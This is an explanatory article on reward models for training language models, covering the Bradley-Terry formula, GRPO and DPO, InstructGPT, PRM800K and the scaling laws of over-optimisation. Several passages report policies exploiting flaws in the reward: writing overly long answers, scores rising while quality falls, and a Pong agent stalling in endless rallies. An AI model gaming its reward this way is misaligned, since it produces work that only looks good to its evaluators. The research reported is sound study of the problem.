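# Reward models for language models, from Bradley-Terry scores to written critiques

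## What reward models and critics do, and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges a language model's answers so that training can make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The language model being trained is called the "policy". For several years most reward models were scalar, meaning they took a question and an answer and returned one number. Since 2024 many laboratories have moved to generative reward models, which are language models that give their score or verdict in text they write. That text often begins with a critique, a written account of what is right or wrong with the answer. Writing a critique takes far more computing time than returning a number, so it matters whether the critique improves the judgement.

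Some answers can be checked without a learned judge. A program can run unit tests on code or compare the result of a calculation with the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe two limits of such checkers in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They need problems whose correct answer is available, and many give only a pass or fail at the end of a solution, which is little help in finding the step that went wrong. Nobody can write a comparable rule for a letter of condolence or for advice about a lease, but people can still tell a good letter from a bad one. A reward model is an attempt to imitate those judgements well enough to apply them to huge numbers of answers that no person will read.

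*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual preparation for training. Developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers, sample pairs of answers from it, and ask people which answer in each pair is better. Such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. Developers then fit a reward model to the choices. In the training loop, the policy generates answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The loop then repeats with new questions.

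The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. It is there because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to the ones it was fitted to. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as training goes on, the policy produces less and less familiar text and the reward model has to extrapolate. If it extrapolates badly, its scores can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

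### From comparisons to scores

The labels have the form "A is better than B", but the loop needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the two. Give every answer a score r, and suppose that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives about 0.95.

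The method of scoring things by comparing them in pairs is about a century old and came out of psychology and chess. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person shown the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions may choose differently. He assumed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates, and he defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest of his five cases, all specimens fluctuate by the same amount, so the share of judgements that favour specimen A over specimen B depends only on the distance between them on the scale. This is nearly the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

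The logistic version comes from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player a positive strength u, so that A beats B with probability u_A / (u_A + u_B). Substituting u = e^r gives the formula above. In *Introductory note to 1928*, a commentary on Zermelo's paper (which some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929), Glickman remarks that Zermelo asserted the formula without arguing for it. Zermelo then chose the strengths that made the actual tournament results most probable, a method now called maximum likelihood that was quite new at the time. He tested it on the New York tournament of 1924.

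Hardly anyone followed this up for 25 years. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model, independently according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). They worked on taste testing, and the model was named after them. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that comparing samples in pairs suits this work because taste has no natural measuring scale and tasters, whose senses tire, do better with a few samples at a time. He also credits Zermelo with proposing the model first. Both Bradley and Hamilton and colleagues report that Thurstone's curve and the logistic one give very similar results in practice.

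Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. No taster compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but their fitted strengths are 0.229 and 0.143, so the model predicts that tasters would pick version 3 over version 4 about 62% of the time. A reward model depends on the same kind of inference, because people have compared almost none of the answers it will score. The inference assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1. Single scores therefore can't accurately represent circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

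In another of Bradley's examples, from the 1952 paper, two judges taste pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge's choices give the diets strengths of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, and the second judge's give 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. Pooling their choices puts diet 2 first, at 0.43, although the second judge ranked it second. Bradley attributes most of the measured effect to the disagreement between the judges. Developers average judgments in the same way when they pool many people's labels into one reward model.

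### The loss, with numbers

Getting from the formula to a training loss takes one more step, and it is Zermelo's. For any setting of the reward model's weights, the formula assigns a probability to each choice that the labellers made. Multiply these together, treating the choices as independent, and the result is the probability of the whole dataset. Maximum likelihood selects the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the largest value into the smallest, so each pair contributes

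loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse).

Suppose two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that a person prefers the first. If the labeller did prefer the first, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller preferred the second, which had a probability of 0.269, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.731 when the scores disagree with the labeller and 0.269 when they agree, so the wrongly ordered pair has a stronger effect on the weights.

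Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Only differences between scores carry meaning, and a score of 6.2 means nothing by itself. Rafailov and colleagues state a stronger result, that adding an amount that depends only on the question to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the penalised objective. So if an answer about tax law scores 6.2 and an answer about a poem scores 3.1, we can't conclude from the scores which is better.

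The loss also doesn't account for how strongly a labeller preferred one response. A slight preference and an overwhelming one are both recorded as "A over B" and count the same. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Meta's Llama 2 team tried to fix this by adding a term to the loss that required a wider score gap where labellers had reported a stronger preference. The Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements.

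Zermelo could estimate one number per chess player because he had a fixed list of players. There is no fixed list of possible answers, so a reward model has to compute each score from the answer's text. Lambert describes the common construction, which keeps the whole language model and adds a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (the last word fragment of the answer) into a single number. Training on the loss above adjusts the language model and the new layer together, usually for one pass through the data, because more passes risk overfitting.

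### Updating the policy: GRPO and DPO

Much early work in this area updated the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which reinforces answers that do better than expected. PPO gets its estimate of how well an answer should do from a second network, which predicts future reward from a partial answer. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward model usually gives a score only at the last one.

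Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does away with that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced it. For each question the policy samples a group of answers, the reward model scores all of them, and the group itself supplies the expectation. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

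With four answers scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers that of every token in the last. GRPO limits how far a single update can go and includes a KL penalty in the loss. Adding 5 to all four scores would again leave the advantages unchanged, which suits a reward model trained on comparisons. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, and reinforcement learning raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This result does not compare GRPO with PPO. DeepSeek's paper also describes a variant that rewards individual reasoning steps, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

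Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues start from the penalised objective and solve for the policy that would maximise it. In that solution the reward of an answer equals β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer and π_ref the probability under the reference copy, plus a term that depends only on the question. The extra term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

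loss = −log σ(β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)]).

This is the loss from the previous section with the policy's own log-probability ratios in place of scores. Training needs only a file of preference pairs and does not sample from the policy. Pan and colleagues mention the drawback that a fixed file of pairs does not adapt as the policy's behaviour changes.

The word "critic" has two largely unrelated senses in this literature. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) presents GRPO as a remedy for PPO's "critic bottleneck", and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO as forgoing the critic model. Both papers use the word for the value critic, a network that predicts future reward. It outputs numbers, learns alongside the policy from the policy's own answers, and has no use after training. In research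 on written feedback, a critic is a model trained to write critiques for a person or another model to use. A laboratory can use GRPO, which has no value critic, to train this second kind of critic.

### How researchers test a reward model

The easiest test to run is agreement with held-out preferences. Researchers keep some pairs with a known better answer out of training, then count how often the reward model ranks that answer higher. Random guessing scores 50%. RewardBench, which its lead author, Lambert, calls the first benchmark for reward models, applies this test to prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected answer. RM-Bench uses harder pairs. Its wrong answers can differ from the right ones by a subtle error, and its answers come in plain and elaborate styles, so a reward model that rewards length or formatting scores lower. JudgeBench tests language models acting as judges, using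 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to questions of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A good result on JudgeBench is evidence that a judge can detect errors, but much weaker evidence that it shares people's taste in writing such as condolence letters.

A second test is best-of-N selection. The tester samples N answers to each question, keeps the one the reward model ranks highest, and checks the kept answers by an independent standard, such as the share that are correct. Best-of-N is also a practical use of a reward model, since it improves the answers people see without changing the policy. Its results can differ greatly from pairwise accuracy. Suppose there are sixteen answers, eight right and eight wrong, and the reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one, except for one wrong answer that it places first. It ranks 56 of the 64 right-wrong pairs correctly,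 an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 still returns a wrong answer.

How well generative reward models appear to perform depends partly on the test. Lambert reports that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model evaluations, though most of the generative models he cites date from 2024. Liu and colleagues survey reasoning tasks and find that, in some settings, generative reward models typically beat scalar ones built on the same base model, especially in best-of-N selection. The two findings are compatible, but reading only one would make the question seem more settled than it is.

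The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and measure how good the policy becomes. This takes a lot of compute because each reward model needs its own training run. The results are also hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues list other factors that can affect them, including the reinforcement learning algorithm, the selection of training data and the way the policy samples its answers, all of which must be held fixed for a fair comparison. Still, this test is the closest to what a reward model is for, and Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on preference pairs may not predict its outcome. Their survey reports that reward models that grade each reasoning step are often better for picking among finished solutions, but that rewarding the whole answer can work better in reinforcement learning, partly because the policy learns to exploit errors in the step-by-step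 scores.

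## InstructGPT's reward model, a single score learned from comparisons

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its reward model outputs a single score. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had first tried the core of the method five years earlier, on simulated robots and video games.

### From video clips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. They showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and had them choose the better clip or mark the two as equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the sum of those rewards was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry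 formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on these rewards while people compared new clips of its latest behaviour.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. The researchers asked people to compare clips of behavior rather than score them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

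People occasionally make mistakes even when the choice between two clips is obvious, but the Bradley-Terry formula assigns almost no probability to choosing a clip with a much lower score. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so one mistaken label can add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Without this assumption, the loss from one mistake would grow without limit as the gap between the scores widened.

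They also found that people had to give feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the network captured only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train a scalar reward model, starting from a language model that could already write summaries. The reward model scored only finished summaries. The researchers then trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty. The penalty kept the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on and discouraged the policy from settling on a single way of writing.

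People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. The reward model was also biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

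Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize policies against an earlier version of the reward model. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

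### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the much wider range of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. They first wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in this stage, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations like these. The fine-tuned model became the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

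The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking is faster than comparing pairs separately, because a ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Across 33,000 prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

These pairs are far from independent, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by putting every pair from a prompt into the same update and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. This also saved computing time because the reward model processed each answer only once.

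Suppose a contractor ranks four answers, and the reward model's scores for them, from best to worst, are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. The gaps for the six pairs are 1, 1.5, 3, 0.5, 2 and 1.5. Their losses are 0.313, 0.201, 0.049, 0.474, 0.127 and 0.201, and the average is 0.228. The loss for the second and third answers, which are half a point apart, is about a third of the total.

To make the reward model, the team replaced the fine-tuned model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters, because it saved computing time and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. They also shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged a score of zero.

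In the last stage, the team trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. A KL penalty at each token discouraged the policy from drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started from. The value critic started from the reward model's weights. The final InstructGPT models also trained on ordinary text in this stage, because models trained with reinforcement learning alone had become worse at some public benchmarks.

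Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Many of these contractors had labelled training data, but those who had labelled none of it had similar preferences. Fine-tuning on demonstrations accounted for part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added to it.

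The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. So a reward model matched a labeller's choice about as often as another labeller did.

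It's hard to tell how much better InstructGPT's reward model could have done, because that depends on how the labellers' disagreement was distributed. If the disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, each pair would split the labellers about 84 to 16, and a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would agree with a labeller 84% of the time. If the labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, that model would agree with a labeller only about 73% of the time.

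The score also had to combine several criteria. Contractors had instructions to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Nobody can tell from a single number which of these criteria it reflects.

### Over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation in detail would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

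The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α is the initial benefit of optimisation, and β is how quickly the damage builds up. For best-of-n, the formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up well when they then tested it on up to 60,000 answers.

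Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty, which InstructGPT also used, had only the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

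They think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will write answers far longer than anyone wants. Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes should reduce the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula predicts that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. This agrees with the earlier experience with Pong.

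The main weakness of this experiment is that it uses a gold model in place of human judges. The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies and may make the same mistakes, and it can't show what happens when labellers themselves choose answers that only look good. The human judgements of summaries in 2020 confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they don't confirm the exact formulas.

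Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concluding that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. K should therefore grow with log M to make full use of the data without over-optimising. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from more data, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%.

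In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The experiments are more convincing than the accompanying proof, which assumes that the true values of different answers are independent, even though real reward models are useful because similar answers tend to have similar values.

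### Cycles, ties and divided labellers

Some failures of the Bradley-Terry formula don't go away with more data. Suppose people prefer answer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. To predict a probability of 2/3, the formula needs a gap of ln 2, or 0.693, between two scores. Three such gaps would add up to 2.08. But

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

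whatever the scores are. The best the model can do is to give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Its loss is then 0.693 per comparison, while a predictor that knew the true proportions would have a loss of 0.637. The difference looks small, but a policy trained on these scores would learn nothing about which answer to give. Ranking the answers anyway, as A, B, C, would match people's choices only five times in nine.

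Such a cycle can arise even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. InstructGPT's labelling method makes cycles hard to notice because a contractor who puts answers in order can't produce one. Cycles can only arise when different people's rankings are combined.

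Ties are another problem, because the formula only gives probabilities for "A is better" and "B is better". Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, so the loss for that pair is lowest when the two scores are equal. However, a pair that everyone considers equally good then looks the same as a pair where half the labellers strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

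The same thing happens with uneven splits. If 60% of labellers always want a brief answer and 40% always want a detailed one, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Labellers who each choose the brief answer 60% of the time would produce the same gap. In both cases training pushes the policy towards brief answers for everyone, though in the first it would be better to find out what each person wants.

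A reward model can preserve this information by predicting more than one number. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. If an answer divides labellers, its distribution can have one peak near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every distribution has the same single-peaked shape.

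A distribution of ratings for each answer can even represent a mild cycle. Let A's rating be 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, all with equal probability. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. But if we take the average rating as the reward, all three answers get 5, and the reward no longer represents the cycle.

The 32-billion-parameter version of this model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. But the Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the four, and the models differ in more than their loss, so the higher average is weak evidence that predicting distributions works better.

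### Whether only the order matters

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024, published at ICLR 2025), Sun, Shen and Ton asked why the Bradley-Terry formula works for reward models. It works for rating chatbots because each chatbot is compared many times. One public ranking uses 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward-model dataset with N answers often has only N/2, because each answer appears in one pair, and that is far too few to estimate each score separately.

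The Bradley-Terry formula is correct if every answer has one true value and each annotator sees that value with some personal bias added. The difference between the biases for two answers must also follow a logistic distribution and be independent from one comparison to the next. Annotators who consistently prefer brief answers violate these assumptions, because their bias depends on the answer.

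Under these assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that the score differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof is for a small neural network whose input is an embedding, a fixed numerical summary of the text. It also requires that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, that preferences are rarely close to certain, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

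The result justifies the method in principle but doesn't help much in deciding how much data to collect. The main factor in the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where s measures how smooth the true preferences are and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With s = 2 and d = 1,000, a million times more data would shrink this factor by only about 3%. Actual reward models may learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

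Sun and colleagues then argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities as long as it puts answers in the right order. This is clearly true for best-of-N, which picks the same answer if we cube all the scores, but less clearly true for reinforcement learning, where the size of the scores matters. In the earlier GRPO example, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 gave advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Cubing the scores to 8, 1, 1 and 0 keeps the order but changes the advantages to +1.72, −0.47, −0.47 and −0.78, so training now discourages the two middle answers instead of leaving them alone.

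If only the order of the answers matters, simpler methods are possible. One proposed alternative splits up the pairs, labels each answer as a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier on those labels. The reward for an answer is the classifier's log-odds that it is a winner. This method discards the information about which answers were compared with each other, but it works with any standard classification method, including decision trees.

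The comparison between Bradley-Terry models and classifiers covered more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of requests, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models provided the labels, with artificial errors added. The test was to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose towards 38%, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

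The classifier did better than the Bradley-Terry formula even though the artificial errors followed that formula and therefore met its main assumption. But the artificial labels contained no cycles or opposing groups of labellers, and the researchers didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning. The experiments support using the classifier to choose among finished answers.

They also found that labels were more useful when annotators compared answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes labeling errors more likely. The benefit was greatest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality and mostly disappeared when their quality differed widely. However, the annotator here was a reward model, and a person may find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an answer about tax law.

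### Models that compare two answers directly

Neither the classifier nor the Bradley-Terry model can represent a cycle, because both give each answer a single score. A general-preference model takes two answers together and returns the probability that people prefer the first, so it can return 2/3 for each pair in the cycle. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Munos and colleagues pointed out that the Bradley-Terry model can't capture such preferences and that maximising its score can be a different goal from producing the answers people prefer.

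The two goals can differ even without a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both other answers. But if each pair is equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate. B averages 67.5%, mostly because it almost always beats C, while A averages 60%, so the model ranks B first.

With a general-preference model, there may be no answer that beats all the others, so developers need a new definition of the best policy. One definition from game theory is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to C two times in three, but a policy that chooses each of the three answers a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent.

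The disadvantage of a general-preference model is that it needs more compute. To score 64 answers to a question, the number DeepSeek sampled in its GRPO experiments, a scalar reward model has to process 64 answers. A general-preference model that compares every pair has to make 2,016 comparisons, processing two answers each time. A knockout tournament would need only 63 comparisons, but if the preferences form a cycle, the winner can depend on which answers are paired.

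A single score is probably enough for many tasks. If one solution to a maths problem is correct and another is wrong, labellers have little reason to give preferences that form a cycle, and a simple score that usually ranks the correct solution first meets most of a developer's needs. Something richer is easier to justify for questions of taste or values, where labellers disagree for consistent reasons and a single score hides the disagreement.

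## PRM800K, where people labelled each reasoning step

InstructGPT's labellers judged whole answers. In a maths solution, one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and a reward model trained only on whole-solution labels has to infer where the errors are. Labelling each step provides that information. Researchers call a reward model that scores each step a process reward model, and one that learns from the correctness of final answers an outcome reward model. Step labels are expensive because a person has to read the steps, whereas a program can check a final answer against the known one.

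### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They measured two kinds of error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right-answer solutions in which people found at least one wrong step. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but one of its steps was that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

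"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" first trained policies without a reward model. One policy learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the first policy's contained reasoning errors, compared with 11.4% of the second's.

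The difference nearly disappeared when the team had the reward models choose among 96 solutions per problem. The final-answer error was 14.8% and the trace error 4.4% with the outcome reward model, against 14.1% and 3.5% with the process reward model. The trace errors are very uncertain, and the 4.4% could be anything from 0.6% to 8.3% depending on whether both raters or only one had to spot a mistake.

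The outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than computing the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The experiment was also a weak test of whether step labels produce a better reward model, because people had labelled only 1,560 solutions, so few that the team started the process reward model from the outcome reward model's weights.

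### How OpenAI collected the labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with many more labels, a stronger model and the harder MATH problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable and makes progress, while a neutral one is acceptable but doesn't advance the solution. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular method. OpenAI only admitted labellers who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

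The team repeatedly retrained a process reward model on the labels collected so far, then sent labellers the wrong-answer solutions that this model scored highest, rather than a random sample. Each of these solutions contains at least one step that the model misjudged, so its labels are especially informative. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer, although 73% of the steps are correct. In a later simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

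Labellers stopped at the first negative step for about 95% of the dataset. This limited their work, since finding the first mistake takes about as much effort as judging without an answer key whether a solution is correct. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner, because both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only its position. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for stopping at the first mistake. If one step concludes that x = 2 when x is really 3, the next step may be valid algebra with the wrong number, and it is debatable whether to call it correct.

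### Scoring a five-step solution

The process reward model predicts a label at the end of each step. It learns from pointwise labels rather than pairs of answers, so it does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. If p is the predicted probability that a step is correct, the loss is −log p for a step the labeller accepted and −log(1 − p) for one they rejected. OpenAI's model predicts all three labels, but the team counted neutral steps as correct when scoring. A p of 0.9 is an estimate that the step has a 90% chance of being right, whereas a Bradley-Terry score can only be interpreted by comparing it with another score.

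One problem from OpenAI's labelling interface is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. Here are two possible solutions, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Solution A | p | Solution B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | The same | 0.99 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | The same | 0.98 |
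| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | The same | 0.97 |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.96 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.10 |
| 5 | x = 14 | 0.95 | x = 7 | 0.60 |

Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they compute by multiplying the step probabilities. Solution A scores 0.86 and solution B scores 0.056. The 0.60 for B's last step is unreliable, because the model was trained on almost no labels for steps after a mistake.

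If solution B were a training example, the labeller would accept steps 1 to 3, reject step 4 and stop. The losses for steps 1 to 4 would be 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.105, and step 5 would add nothing. An outcome label would mark the whole solution as wrong without indicating that the mistake was in multiplying out a bracket.

Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.98 each scores 0.67, below the 0.69 for a five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and a doubtful one at 0.75. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this, but it made little difference in OpenAI's tests, where 77.6% of problems were solved this way and 78.2% by multiplying.

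### OpenAI's best-of-N results

The process reward model reached 78.2% by choosing the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems kept out of training. An outcome reward model did slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. The process reward model beat both at every number of solutions tested, and its lead grew as the number rose.

OpenAI also tried 234 questions from recent American exams that the models could not have seen in training. Choosing from 100 solutions to each question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome reward model did worse than voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. On the 84 maths competition questions, it did much better than voting and got only about three fewer right than the process reward model.

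These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the type of label may not fully explain the gap. To isolate its effect, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, labelled by their large process reward model instead of people. One group of small models learned from the large model's step labels. Another learned only whether the large model had accepted every step, and a third learned whether the final answer was right. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Final-answer checks did worst, partly because they reward solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

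These results are good evidence that step labels help a reward model choose among finished solutions in mathematics, though the labels in the controlled comparison came from a model. They also fit with DeepMind's earlier result. Lightman and colleagues' curves suggest that a small number of step labels helps about as much as a large number of outcome labels, and that a larger number of step labels helps more. But OpenAI didn't train a policy with either reward model.

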